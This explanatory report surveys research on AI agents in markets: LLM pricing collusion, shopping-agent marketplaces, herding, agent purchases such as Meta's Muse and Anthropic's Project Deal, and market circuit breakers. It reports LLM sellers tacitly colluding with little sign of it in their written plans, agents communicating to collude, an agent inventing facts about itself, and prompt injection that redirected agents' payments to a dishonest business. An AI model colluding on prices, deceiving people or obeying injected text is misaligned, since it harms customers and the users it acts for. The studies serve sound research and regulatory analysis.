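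The plans therefore have a small effect. Even with the second version of the instructions, prices were about 0.22 above the competitive level. Only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the agents' plans mentioned a price war, so someone searching the plans for signs of coordination would have found little.

Asking the model directly would not have helped either. In October 2024 the researchers asked ChatGPT, running GPT-4, whether using it to help set their prices would lead them to collude. The answer was no, and a shopkeeper asking in good faith could get the same one.

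### The model, the mix and what each agent sees

*Who Leads and Who Collects* extends the experiment to four sellers and models from four companies. It uses the cheapest model each company offered in September 2026, with reasoning switched off or set to its minimum. The competitive price in this market is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05. When all four sellers used Claude Haiku 4.5, their profits were 79% of the way from the competitive to the monopoly level. The figure was 72% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and 24% for DeepSeek Flash.

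Sellers using GPT-5 nano made no extra profit because their prices drifted above the monopoly level and drove customers away. Customers fared worst in this market, but an authority that looked only for high profits would have found nothing wrong.

Mixing the models did not reliably lower prices. Compared with single-model markets of the same models, markets that included Gemini were more collusive and those that included Claude were less so. Only the market with one seller per model was significantly less collusive than the average single-model market. In mixed markets, DeepSeek sellers earned the most, followed by Claude, Gemini and GPT. Gemini tended to pull prices up, while its rivals charged a few cents less and took its customers. Once prices had settled, Gemini responded only about one time in five when a rival newly undercut it, so fear of punishment was probably not the only thing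 keeping prices high.

In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) found that how a firm connects a model to the market can matter as much as which model it uses. In their simulated market, sellers offered identical products and the cheapest took every sale, which normally pushes prices close to cost. In one set-up, an agent saw the full history of both sellers' prices and chose a new price every period. In another, it saw only a summary of its own results and, every 25 or 50 periods, set the probabilities used to draw its prices at random. When two agents with the first set-up competed, prices stayed high and customers received 15% of the gains from trade. When both had the second, prices fell almost to cost and customers received 95%.

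To find out which difference mattered, the researchers changed one feature at a time in a market with differentiated products. Asking for probabilities instead of a single price left prices high. Hiding the rival's prices, or replacing the price history with a summary, roughly halved the markup over the competitive price.

Hiding prices is not a dependable remedy, however. In one run with Gemini 3 Flash, an agent that could not see its rival's prices faced one that could. The first agent learned from its own sales that high prices were still profitable, raised its own prices after its rival did, and took 71% of the profit. Bichler and his co-authors ran each of these mixed markets only once, so the results don't show how often this happens.

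Forbidding collusion in the prompt may not work either. *Who Leads and Who Collects* reports that Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested such a prohibition in 2026 with GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, in a market where two firms choose how much to produce. The prohibition did not reduce collusion, but an enforcement mechanism outside the agents did.

### Taking the first offer

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market, built mainly at Microsoft, in which customers' agents deal with the agents of restaurants or building contractors. A customer's agent can search, ask questions and pay, and a business's agent can reply and propose an order. The larger version has 100 customers and 300 businesses, all invented.

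A typical customer wants a particular dish from a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. An order that meets every requirement is worth twice the average price of the dishes, and any other order is worth nothing. If the dish costs $11 on average, an order at $10 scores $12 when the restaurant has both features and minus $10 when it is missing either one.

When the researchers gave each agent three well-matched businesses to choose from, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible total score. When the agents had to search for themselves, they chose worse when they saw more results. Going from 3 results to 100 lowered the total score by 4% for GPT-4o, 44% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, and 65% for Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses no matter how many they saw.

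The agents also tended to accept the first offer that arrived. Depending on the model and the type of business, they took the first of three proposals between 60% and 100% of the time and hardly ever took the third. The customer loses nothing if the three offers are equal, but an agent that pays before the others arrive cannot compare them. Businesses in such a market would gain more by replying faster than by improving their offers, and might end up in a speed race like that of high-frequency traders. Software that made agents collect several offers before paying might prevent much of this.

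Bansal and colleagues also tested whether a business could win orders by manipulating the agents. They added fake awards, invented reviews or scares about rivals' hygiene to the business's description. They also tried *prompt injection*, hiding text in the description that looks like an instruction to the agent, such as an order always to choose this restaurant. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly all of these attempts. GPT-4o and two small open models were vulnerable, and prompt injection often redirected all their payments to the dishonest business.

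All these models are more than a year old, and newer ones may make better choices and resist manipulation better. The experiments also didn't allow either side to learn. A real business could keep rewriting its description until one version worked, and real customers could stop using an agent that bought badly.

### Following the crowd, or ignoring it

Investors *herd* when they make the same trades at the same time because they follow one another. Suppose a share's price is fixed, and each investor has a private tip about the share that is right 70% of the time. The first two investors get favorable tips and buy. A third with an unfavorable tip should buy too, because two favorable tips outweigh one unfavorable one. Later investors therefore learn nothing from the third purchase, so a long line of buyers may be relying on just two tips.

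Hansen and Lee (2025), in the Federal Reserve paper *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, repeated a 2009 experiment on herding, replacing its 32 financial professionals with language models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Amazon's Nova Pro. The agents followed their private information in 61% to 97% of decisions, depending on the version of the experiment, compared with 46% to 51% for the professionals. The agents let others' trades override that information in at most 9% of decisions, compared with about 20% for the professionals. When the agents did so, they usually traded against the trend.

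This was not always wise, since other investors' trades can contain useful information. When Hansen and Lee added guidance on how to maximise profit, which the professionals had not received, the agents set their own signals aside when that was the better choice, though they remained reluctant to herd. A bank would probably give its trading agents similar guidance, so the first result may overstate how independent real agents would be.

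The agents were also sensitive to labels. When the researchers used red for good news and green for bad, very few of their decisions were rational, even though the instructions explained what the colours meant.

*Ex Machina*, a European Central Bank paper by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, studies investors who must decide whether to take their money out of a fund early. Each withdrawal gives the remaining investors more reason to leave, as in a bank run. If the fund's investments are very good or very bad, the right choice does not depend on what other investors do. Between those extremes, each investor should stay if the others will stay and leave if they will leave.

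Q-learning investors settled on a common rule, but withdrew too often once the fund carried a risk of default. They stopped staying in after a few bad experiences, much as the trading programs studied by Dou and his co-authors abandoned large orders after bad luck. Language-model investors worked out the expected return and were largely unaffected by the default risk. But in the middle range they disagreed about what the others would do, so some withdrew and some stayed, which made the outcome hard to predict. Giving each of them a slightly different private estimate of the fund's prospects made their decisions more consistent.

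Language models coordinated easily in the pricing experiments, probably because the sellers saw many periods of each other's prices and could settle on one that had worked before. The fund investors, however, decided only once and had no history to guide them. Hansen and Lee's traders did see earlier trades, but only as evidence about the asset's value, so matching the others' trades did not in itself benefit them.

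Anand and colleagues describe Alejandro Lopez-Lira's 2025 simulation of a stock market, in which language-model traders face value investors, trend-followers, market makers and contrarians. Whether a crowd forms in such a market must depend partly on how many of each kind the researcher includes.

Agents may still make the same trades even though they showed little herding in these experiments. Hansen and Lee deliberately left out *model monoculture*, in which many participants rely on the same or similar models. If a million investors use the same model and it misreads a news story, they may all sell at once without watching one another.

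### When one model advises everyone

*Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) simulates what might happen if AI agents managed many people's savings. Each agent forms a view of 20 shares, chooses a portfolio, checks its risk and trades. The risk check follows automatic rules. For example, half the agents sell when prices become more volatile, and some halve their holdings after a 15% loss. These rules protect each client, but they can make many agents sell together.

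In a simplified version, the total fall is:

total fall = initial fall ÷ (1 − κ)

Here κ (kappa) is the further fall that results from the selling triggered by each 1% fall. If κ is 0.5, an initial fall of 2% causes another 1%, then another 0.5%, and so on, for a total of 4%. The value of κ rises in proportion to the share of the market that the agents manage. Suppose it is 0.25 when they manage 5%:

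| Share of the market that agents manage | κ | Total fall after an initial 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.25 | 2.7% |
| 10% | 0.50 | 4% |
| 15% | 0.75 | 8% |
| 20% | 1.00 | No limit |

Like the booksellers' spiral and the mutual fund's sale in 2010, this process gets out of control once each round is at least as large as the one before. It never came close to that point in the full simulation, where each additional sale moves the price less than the one before, which limits any spiral. Even when Kohli removed that limit and gave every agent the automatic rules, the estimated κ reached only 0.06, enough to turn a 2% fall into about 2.1%. Most of the damage in the simulation came from the size of the simultaneous selling rather than from the feedback.

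Kohli measured the damage as a five-day fall so large that the agents' own trading causes a worse one only 1% of the time. That fall was 0.6% when agents managed 1% of the market, 1.4% at a 5% share and 2.2% at 15%. When he replayed real share prices from the 2020 crash with agents managing 10% of the market, the 40% fall became almost 9 percentage points deeper. In the slower decline of 2008, the agents sold early and bought back before the bottom, so the final fall was slightly smaller.

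One provider accounted for about 80% of chatbot use in September 2026, and different providers' models tend to agree with each other anyway. Kohli calculated that the views of millions of clients' agents would then vary about as much as those of two independent investors. Yet splitting the clients equally among ten providers made almost no difference to market-wide falls. An agent that prefers one share usually buys it by selling another, so shared opinions concentrate money in particular shares without taking it out of the market. By contrast, giving the agents different settings for their automatic selling rules cut the measure of damage by about half.

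Using several models protects a market against one model's error, but not against false news that reaches them all. Kohli fed false bad news to a single provider's agents for five days. The market fell by about 1.05% if that provider served 80% of clients, 0.67% if it served 40%, and 0.19% if it served 10%. When the false news reached every provider, the market fell by about 1.2% however the clients were divided.

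Kohli's agents follow formulas and are not language models, although he based the similarity of their views on measurements of real language models. The simulation also has no bargain-hunters or arbitrageurs who anticipate the selling. Such traders might soften a fall, or they might profit by selling first. The finding that shared opinions don't harm the market as a whole depends on those opinions being mostly about which shares to prefer. If all the models rated shares in general as too expensive, the result would look more like that of the false-news test.

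The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, is preparing an experiment jointly with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. *Project Logos* (2026) will have language-model agents manage portfolios in a simulated market and compare them with managers that follow fixed rules. One aim is to find out what makes the agents' decisions more or less alike. In June 2026 BIS listed the project as ongoing, with no results yet.

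### Real money and familiar puzzles

These experiments leave out the owners who would lose money in a real market. A shop manager whose agent priced above the monopoly level, as GPT-5 nano did, would probably notice the lost sales within weeks and change the agent's instructions. Real owners could also make matters worse by letting their agents communicate. Fish and her co-authors allowed their agents no contact except through prices, but they cite a 2026 experiment by the company Andon Labs in which agents could communicate in other ways and did so to collude.

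Goldstein defended the Q-learning simulations by arguing that such a program cannot detect that it is in an experiment. That defence is weaker for language models. A market with numbered rounds, a cost of exactly 1.00 and no named product looks like a textbook exercise, and the model's training data may have included similar exercises. Anand and colleagues argue that their agents were not just repeating known solutions, because the partial withdrawals in the middle range did not match the theory. Fish and her co-authors note that pricing agents may already be learning from published antitrust cases and from papers like their own. If so, research on collusion could make future models better at colluding.

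## AI agents already buying, paying and trading

The agents in those experiments spent invented money. By late 2026 millions of people could let an agent spend their real money, but the companies that run these agents have disclosed little about how often people do this.

An agent can take part in a purchase in three ways. It can advise a person, who then decides and pays. It can buy from a business that built its website and customer service for people. Or it can deal with another agent that acts for the business, in which case there may be no person reading the exchange. In June 2026 Breeden said that shopping agents mostly gave advice and people still made the purchases themselves, though technology companies, payment systems and merchants were working to automate that step. Ten weeks later Meta released an agent that can complete purchases.

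### Ten million accounts and no count of purchases

Meta's agent Muse browses the web, sends emails and books travel. It also bargains for its user, according to *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent that books, buys and negotiates* (Constantin, 2026). *Meta tackles agentic AI with the launch of Muse* (Schenck, 2026) reports that Muse plans a task itself and carries out the plan once the user authorises it. A second agent, Sentinel, helps check that Muse does nothing online that the user has not approved.

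On 21 October, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told analysts that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Muse. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*, reports that a quarter of them used it daily, that shopping was the most common use, and that the average purchase was over $200. These are Meta's own figures, and they don't include the number of purchases, so total spending can't be calculated from them. The total would be about $20 million if one account in a hundred had bought a single $200 item, and about $500 million if every daily user had bought one.

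The headline of that article also counted people who had "set up" accounts as people who had "used" Muse. The Associated Press story by Veiga (2026), *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates*, gave the figure as a number of accounts. The average may also mislead, because a few flights and hotel stays can pull it well above what a typical shopper spends.

The best sign of real spending is that Meta had to ask Stripe, which processes Muse's payments, to raise credit limits in the first week. Zuckerberg did not say by how much, and Stripe declined to comment to Fortune, though it presumably knows how many payments it has processed. Meta also plans to charge businesses a fee when Muse helps complete a sale, so it will need a record of each sale. The businesses will have their own records, and an auditor could compare the two, as PwC did with advertising.

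Meta's Muse topped Apple's App Store in September, according to CBS News' *Meta's Muse personal agent is a hit*, but Neil Saunders, a retail analyst quoted in the article, would not call this a tipping point. *Meta's new AI can shop, choose and check out* (Sataua, 2026) reports that most consumers say they do not trust AI enough to let it spend their money. Muse can be popular even if most people do not want an agent to shop for them, since 10 million accounts would cover fewer than 3% of the people in the two countries.

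OpenAI's competing agents, called Dots, appeared in September. CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* lists travel arrangements among their tasks, and Prayoga (2026), in *OpenAI Perluas Akses Agen AI Dots ke Pengguna ChatGPT Plus*, adds shopping. On 2 December, OpenAI extended them to ChatGPT Plus subscribers worldwide (*Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*). Availability is an even weaker measure of use than the number of accounts. OpenAI switched Dots on by default for its large corporate customers, so a count of everyone with access would include many people who never use them.

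One of OpenAI's examples shows how easily an agent can go from advising its user to dealing on the user's behalf. A Dot notices that a television its user bought a few weeks ago is now $300 cheaper, checks the shop's price-match policy, and requests a refund once the user approves. If the shop handles such requests with a chatbot, two programs will settle the refund, even if neither company thinks of it as trade between agents.

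### Why web traffic is a poor substitute

Counts of automated web traffic can't replace the missing purchase figures, because they include software that isn't shopping, such as search engines' crawlers, programs that copy text to train models, and programs that check rivals' prices. The software that Chen, Mislove and Wilson used to record Amazon prices must have made nearly 95,000 page requests a day without buying anything. Even among agents that do buy, one that looks at 50 shops before buying from one of them adds far more to the count than one that goes straight to the cheapest.

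Automated visits can also pass for human ones, as Zhukov's fake readers did. A shopping agent that opens pages and fills in forms as a person would may look like a human customer in the shop's records, even if nobody intended to deceive the shop.

Meta expects this to change. It is working with partners including Shopify and Walmart on a Personal Agent Protocol, a standard for how consumers' agents deal securely with businesses' agents. Susan Li, Meta's finance chief, expects the market to move away from "agents attempting to navigate every digital experience like a human". Companies using such a standard could count purchases between agents directly. But Li also expects uneven adoption, because some businesses want to keep their direct relationship with customers. Breeden added that AI companies and payment systems may each develop their own protocols and create closed systems. Each would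 then be able to count only some of the purchases between agents.

Even without such a standard, an agent that shops online is often reacting to software, such as the repricing programs on Amazon.

### 186 deals between agents

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a trial in which agents handled both sides of real sales. In December 2025 the company recruited 69 of its employees in San Francisco and gave each a $100 budget. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, interviewed them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy and how their agent should bargain. Claude agents then advertised the goods and haggled over them on the company's Slack for a week, and no person approved any of the deals. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. Afterwards the employees met and exchanged the goods, which ranged from a snowboard to a bag of ping-pong balls.

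The agents made some odd mistakes. One bought its owner a snowboard identical to the one he already had. Another, while arranging for an employee to spend a day with a colleague's dog, said it had been busy moving into a new home. The false claim did no harm, but an agent that invents facts about itself might also invent facts about the goods it is selling.

Anthropic ran four copies of the market at once with the same people, but only one copy led to real exchanges. In two copies, including the real one, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's leading model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. For the same item, an Opus agent earned $2.68 more on average than a Haiku agent when selling and paid $2.45 less when buying. The average price was about $20, so these gains were 12% to 13% of the price. In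 one case, the same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bicycle when Opus was selling it and $38 when Haiku was.

The people represented by the weaker model, Haiku, did not seem to notice. Participants rated the fairness of each deal from 1 to 7, with 4 meaning fair to both sides, and the ratings averaged 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku. Twenty-eight people had Opus in one of the mixed markets and Haiku in the other. Without knowing which model had represented them in each, 17 ranked their Opus results higher and 11 ranked their Haiku results higher. A split at least that uneven would happen by chance about one time in three.

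This is a legibility problem even though the agents negotiated in plain English that anyone could follow. To see that $38 was a poor price for the bicycle, the seller would have needed to know what a different agent would have got from the same buyer. Anthropic knew this only because it had run the market more than once.

The price comparison comes mostly from markets in which no goods changed hands, although the participants did not know which market was real. They were volunteers from Anthropic, which made the agents, and they were dealing with colleagues. A business trying to exploit a customer's agent would have behaved differently, and Anthropic mentions prompt injection as a danger.

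In Project Deal, the instructions people gave their agents mattered less than which model the agents used. People who told their agents to bargain hard did not get significantly better prices after Anthropic adjusted for their higher asking prices. But in the pricing experiments by Fish and her co-authors, a few closing lines in the prompt changed prices a lot. Their agents faced the same rival for 300 periods, so a small difference in approach could build up, while each sale in Project Deal happened once. With only 69 participants, Anthropic could also have missed a modest effect.

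### What trading firms allow

Financial firms have let software trade for decades, but they are much more cautious about newer AI agents. In June, Breeden said that firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk work, but warned that this could change quickly. Five months later, the traders St. Clair interviewed still thought agentic trading was a long way off. One of their reasons was the value of human relationships, which probably matter more when a dealer negotiates a large bond sale by phone than in an anonymous order book.

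JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades by itself, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Financial Times story. "AI" must be meant narrowly here, because automated systems already do most futures trading. A conventional program that buys when a signal appears presumably does not count as AI, but it is less clear whether the firms would count one that acts on a neural network's forecast.

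In the October survey by the Bank of England and the FCA, many more firms had agents with some freedom to act than had broadly autonomous ones. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) gives the shares among firms that completed the full survey:

| What the firm's agents may do | Share of firms |
|---|---|
| Support decisions that people control | 80% |
| Take actions within defined restrictions | 46% |
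| Operate with conditional autonomy | 22% |
| Operate with broad autonomy | 2% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because a firm can have agents at several levels. The shares cover every kind of task. *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports that autonomous trading remained limited. The levels describe how much freedom an agent has, regardless of how much it does. An agent that makes thousands of small payments a day within fixed limits belongs in the 46%, while one that makes two unrestricted decisions a week belongs in the 2%.

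The firms may not always know how much freedom they have given their agents. 凤凰网 reports that only 24% told the regulators they understood their outside suppliers' AI systems in depth, and that 81% relied mainly on the suppliers' assurances. When a firm reports how autonomous a purchased agent is, it may therefore be repeating the supplier's description.

A global survey discussed by the law firm Burges Salmon in *An eye on AI in financial services* found that over half of financial firms were experimenting with agents and about 21% had gone beyond pilots. The 21% is close to the 22% in the UK table, but it measures how far projects have progressed, not what the agents may do. Burges Salmon thinks most of the 21% are fintech companies using specialised products with regulatory rules and risk limits built in.

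### Incidents the Bank of England did not name

In November the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) said that recent incidents had illustrated how hard it is to control "both individual agents and multi-agent dynamics". Multi-agent dynamics are what happens when agents respond to one another, as the trading programs did in the flash crash. The passage doesn't name the incidents, so it is unclear what the agents did or whether any were buying or trading.

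The Bank's next sentence connects these developments with cyber and operational risks, which suggests that it had cyber attacks and operational failures in mind more than market disruption. It discusses the autumn's volatile bond markets separately, where it suggests that hedge funds helped push up French government bond yields by reducing their debt-financed positions.

Business Quarter reports that the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for risks to the whole financial system, still considered the use of agents in systemically important functions limited. The committee was concerned that, as use grows, agents might move deposits and investments faster than banks and regulators could respond, even if every agent did what its owner intended. A saver who has to compare interest rates and fill in forms may take weeks to leave a bank, but an agent could move the money overnight,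 and thousands of other savers' agents could do so on the same night.

Minor failures will be harder to count than a bank run. If an agent mistakenly buys someone a second snowboard, the customer will probably return it, and no one will investigate. Some financial institutions have restricted outside agents' access to customer accounts. The committee saw unresolved questions about who should pay when an automated transaction goes wrong. To answer them, a bank will need to know which system started the transaction, for whom, and with what authority. Without records of this, it may be unable to tell whether a wave of withdrawals came from agents or from worried customers.

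## Tests of rules that slow or halt machine trading

Regulators had to adopt rules before researchers agreed on what caused the flash crash of 2010, so most of those rules respond to something measurable, such as a large fall in price or an oversized order, whatever its cause. The effects of such rules are usually hard to test. Regulators usually apply a new rule to a whole market at once, often soon after a crisis, so nobody can compare that market with and without the rule on the same day.

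### Halting the whole market

US exchanges introduced market-wide circuit breakers in 1988, after the Dow Jones index fell 22.6% in one day in 1987. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker ("MWCB") Working Group* (2021), written by exchanges with advice from trading firms, describes the current version. If the S&P 500 falls 7% below its previous close, trading in US shares and share options stops for 15 minutes. A 13% fall causes another 15-minute halt, and a 20% fall closes the market for the day. From 3:25 p.m. only the 20% rule applies.

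The exchanges reached these levels by trial and error. In October 1997 a fall of about 4.5% set off the first halt. When trading resumed, prices soon dropped to the next trigger, at about 7%, which closed the market for the day. The exchanges decided that the triggers were too low and raised the first to 10%. In the flash crash the Dow fell about 9%, too little to halt share trading, so the exchanges lowered the first trigger to 7%.

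The new level had its first test in March 2020, as the pandemic spread:

| Date | Time of the 7% halt (trading opens at 9:30) | S&P 500 at the close |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 | −12% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 | −5.2% |

The Working Group concluded that the halts had calmed the market. After trading resumed, quoted prices swung less from one second to the next, and every share in the index was trading again within 15 minutes. But three of the halts came within six minutes of the opening, when prices tend to swing most, so prices might have settled anyway. On 11 March the index fell as much as 6.07%, short of the trigger, then stopped falling without a halt. Hui Chen, a finance professor quoted by MIT Sloan, has questioned whether the market needed so many pauses when the bad news was real.

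The halt also depended partly on people, because CME did not receive the stock exchanges' automatic halt messages. Its staff listened to a conference call and stopped futures trading by hand. This took about a minute each time, and about 4,400 contracts traded in the meantime. CME has since arranged for futures to reopen five minutes before shares, which gives share traders a price to go by. An SEC order of March 2022 made the circuit breakers permanent.

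### The rush to sell before a halt

A halt can also encourage the selling it is supposed to stop. Suppose an investor who has borrowed to buy shares plans to sell if the market falls 8%. With a halt at 7%, the investor may be unable to sell in time, and so sells at 6% instead, which brings the halt closer. Economists call this the *magnet effect*. In the model in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024), price swings and trading increase sharply as a halt approaches, which makes the halt more likely.

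China's experience seems to fit this theory. On 4 January 2016, its exchanges began using a circuit breaker that stopped trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market after a 7% fall. The market hit both triggers that day and again on 7 January, when it closed after less than half an hour of trading. Regulators suspended the breaker that night. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* finds that the halts failed to stabilise the market and delayed the adjustment of prices.

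These triggers were close to those US exchanges abandoned after 1997. When trading resumed after the first pause, investors knew that a further fall of two percentage points would stop them from selling until the next day. Chinese shares had other reasons to fall that week, including weak economic data and a falling currency, so the trial cannot show how much of the selling the breaker caused.

Research by the World Federation of Exchanges on the US halts of March 2020 found that traders tended to hold back just before trading stopped, rather than rush to trade. The Working Group also found no magnet effect. It reasoned that the index kept falling after the 7% halts but never reached 13%, so neither trigger seemed to attract prices. This is weak evidence, because a rush to beat the 7% halt would have come before it. On 16 March the market reached the trigger one second after opening, and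 it approached the trigger slowly only on 18 March. Both studies also come from the exchange industry, which runs the circuit breakers.

The trigger levels may explain the difference between the two countries. A 15-minute pause with the next trigger six percentage points away gives investors much less reason to sell early than the threat of closing for the day. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* suggests another remedy, basing the trigger on how much prices are swinging instead of how far they have fallen. In its model, this weakens the magnet effect.

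### Price bands for single shares

After shares traded at absurd prices in the flash crash, the exchanges began pausing trading in any share whose price had moved too far. They later replaced these pauses with price bands, known as "limit up-limit down", which block trades at extreme prices.

For large companies, the band is usually 5% either side of the average price over the previous five minutes. If a share has averaged $100, nobody can buy or sell it below $95 or above $105. If the lowest sell offer drops to $95 and stays there for 15 seconds, the exchange pauses trading in the share for five minutes and then reopens it with an auction. The exchange does not need to know why the price fell. If the order book was only briefly empty, new buyers have 15 seconds to appear. If the company has announced terrible news, the price stays at the edge of the band until the auction sets a new one.

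Hughes, Ritter and Zhang (2017), in *"Limit Up-Limit Down" Pilot Plan and Extraordinary Transitory Volatility*, found that large, short-lived price reversals were rarer with price bands than in the period before individual shares had any limits, though other market conditions may also have changed. When they compared the bands with the earlier pauses in trading of single shares, the results varied with the method. Using simulations, *Comparing effects of price limit and circuit breaker in stock exchanges* (2023) found bands and pauses about equally good at limiting falls caused by mistaken orders. Bands did worse when they adjusted to new prices faster than traders cancelled old orders, and sell orders piled up at the lower limit.

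The bands also prevent some trades that both sides want. If the band runs from $9 to $11 and the best bid is $8.90, a seller who would accept $8.90 has to wait. The SEC's *Cornerstone Analysis of Long-Lasting Straddle States* (2017) counted an average of 141 cases a day in which a share's best bid or ask stayed outside the band for at least five minutes. Most involved thinly traded shares. In 24% of cases both the best bid and the best ask were outside the band, which suggests the band was too narrow.

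### Nearly 1,300 halts in one morning

On 24 August 2015, US shares opened sharply lower after a worldwide sell-off. The Trade's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility* reports 1,278 trading halts. About 85% of the day's halts were in exchange-traded funds, according to an estimate in Markets Media's *August Volatility Draws SEC Scrutiny on ETFs*.

An exchange-traded fund holds many shares but trades as one. Arbitrageurs need reliable prices for both the fund and its holdings to keep the two in line. If 20% of a fund's holdings have stopped trading and could be worth 10% less than their last price, the whole fund could be worth 2% less than it appears, so a cautious arbitrageur will not buy it without a discount of more than 2%. If the discount grows large enough, the fund reaches its own price band and stops trading too. Some funds traded at sharp discounts to their holdings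 that morning. Financial Advisor's *NYSE Arca Rules Partly Responsible for August ETF Rout, SEC Says* reports that investors' market orders pushed prices down further.

The way exchanges set the first band of the day also caused unnecessary pauses. If a share had no opening trade, they centred the band on the midpoint between the opening bid and ask. Suppose a share closed at $20 and opened the next day with a bid of $18 and an ask of $40. The midpoint would be $29, so even a band of 20% either side would exclude trades at $20. In July 2016 the exchanges began using the previous closing price instead. Pauses then became less common in such shares, but more of the shares had long periods when the best bid or ask was outside the band.

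The bands had another severe test in March 2020. Law360's *March Trading Halts May Complicate Securities Class Actions* reports that over 28% of shares listed on the two main US exchanges were paused at least once that month, compared with 1.4% in January.

### Limits that firms set for themselves

Other rules are meant to stop bad orders before they reach an exchange. Under the US market access rule, which the SEC adopted in 2010, a broker with direct access to an exchange must automatically reject orders that exceed preset financial limits or look like mistakes. The EU's broader rules, in force since January 2018, require a firm to test its algorithms before using them, limit the price and size of orders, monitor trading as it happens, and have a kill switch that can cancel all its open orders. Britain kept similar rules after leaving the EU.

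A firm can have such limits and still suffer an expensive accident. The US rule had applied for about a year when Knight's unconnected risk monitor failed to stop its faulty router. Citigroup's controls blocked only part of its trader's mistaken order, though a hard limit of even $1 billion on one basket would have stopped all of it.

A regulator can require a limit, but only the firm knows its business well enough to choose the right number. A tight limit blocks some large orders that clients want, so the firm has a commercial reason to set it loosely or let staff override it. Testing a control means sending an absurd order through the same route as real ones, in a safe environment, and checking that the control blocks it.

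It is hard to measure how many accidents these limits prevent. Rejected orders do not appear in public data, while a failure can lead to a fine and a published report. Regulators could make a better estimate by collecting firms' records of rejected orders.

### Trading in batches

Batch auctions are meant to end the race between fast traders. The exchange collects orders for a short period, then executes all matching orders at a single price. If news arrives during that period, a market maker usually has time to cancel an out-of-date offer. A firm that is 10 microseconds faster than its rivals benefits only if the news comes in the last 10 microseconds. If auctions run every five seconds, the chance of that happening is one in 500,000.

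The Taiwan Stock Exchange held auctions every five seconds until 23 March 2020, when it switched to continuous trading. Budish, Cramton and Shim had proposed the reverse change, and their theory predicts that market makers would lose more to fast traders after Taiwan's switch and widen their spreads. Two studies of the switch reached nearly opposite conclusions. *On the Effects of Continuous Trading* (Indriawan, Pascual and Shkilko, 2021) compared 100 large Taiwanese shares with similar Korean ones. *Continuous Trading vs Frequent Batch Auction* (Citadel Securities, 2022) compared the whole exchange with Hong Kong's.

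| Effect of continuous trading | Indriawan and colleagues | Citadel Securities |
|---|---|---|
| Spreads | Quoted spread up 13.3%, effective spread up 5.1% | Slightly narrower |
| Trading volume | Up 5.8% | Up 15% |
| Price swings | Up 5.4% | Down 18% |
| Shares on offer | Down 3.4% at the best prices | More than doubled across five price levels |

The volume figures differ less than they seem to. Citadel Securities subtracted Hong Kong's 80% rise in volume from Taiwan's 95% rise, a difference of 15 percentage points, but dividing 1.95 by 1.80 gives an increase of only about 8% relative to Hong Kong. The figures for shares on offer may also be compatible, since traders could have offered fewer shares at the best price and more at worse ones.

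Indriawan and his co-authors have better evidence on spreads than Citadel Securities. They matched individual shares, left out the worst months of the pandemic, and estimated spreads from the orders left over after each auction. Citadel Securities inferred spreads from price swings over two minutes, and as a market maker it has an interest in continuous trading. Even so, effective spreads rose by only about 1.1 basis points, or $1.10 on a $10,000 trade. Market makers' losses to better-informed traders rose by 36.4%, as the theory predicts, but their other costs and profits fell. In the least traded shares, the two effects cancelled out.

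Neither study can fully isolate the effect of continuous trading. The Taiwan Stock Exchange's *Continuous trading was launched in the Taiwan capital market* (2024) notes that new order types, including market orders, became available at the same time.

Between 2010 and 2014, Taiwan's exchange shortened the interval between auctions from 25 seconds to five, and *Call auction frequency and market quality* (Twu and Wang, 2018) found that the market improved overall. Jagannathan, however, argues that auctions a minute apart would make crashes much less severe, and is puzzled that batch auctions have not caught on. One likely reason is that exchanges earn fees on trading volume, and races to trade first add to that volume.

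### Speed bumps, message fees and taxes

A *speed bump* delays orders without grouping them. The US exchange IEX sends incoming orders through a coil of cable that adds a delay of 350 microseconds, giving the exchange time to update the prices of certain waiting orders before a fast trader can reach them. In 2015 the Canadian exchange TSX Alpha introduced a random delay of one to three milliseconds, but exempted some orders from market makers. Chen, Foley, Goldstein and Ruf found that this helped market makers on Alpha but raised trading costs across the Canadian market. A delay on one exchange can shift the most harmful orders to other exchanges.

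In April 2012, Canada's regulator began charging firms according to how many orders, changes and cancellations they sent. Malinova, Park and Riordan found that message traffic fell by about 30% and spreads widened by about 9%. The fee made it more expensive for market makers to keep their offers up to date.

France began taxing purchases of large French companies' shares at 0.2% in August 2012. Colliard and Hoffmann estimate that trading volume fell by about a tenth and find that the lower volume made the market less liquid. But the tax applied only to shares a buyer still held at the end of the day, so a high-frequency firm that bought and sold the same number of shares that day paid nothing. The results are therefore better evidence about taxing slower investors than about restraining fast machines.

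### Acting without knowing the cause

Price bands, trading halts and order limits can all work even when no one knows what went wrong. A band would block the sale of a $40 share for $16 whether the cause was a software bug, a spoofer or an empty order book. Batch auctions address a particular problem, the race to react first, and would not have stopped Knight's router from sending unwanted orders.

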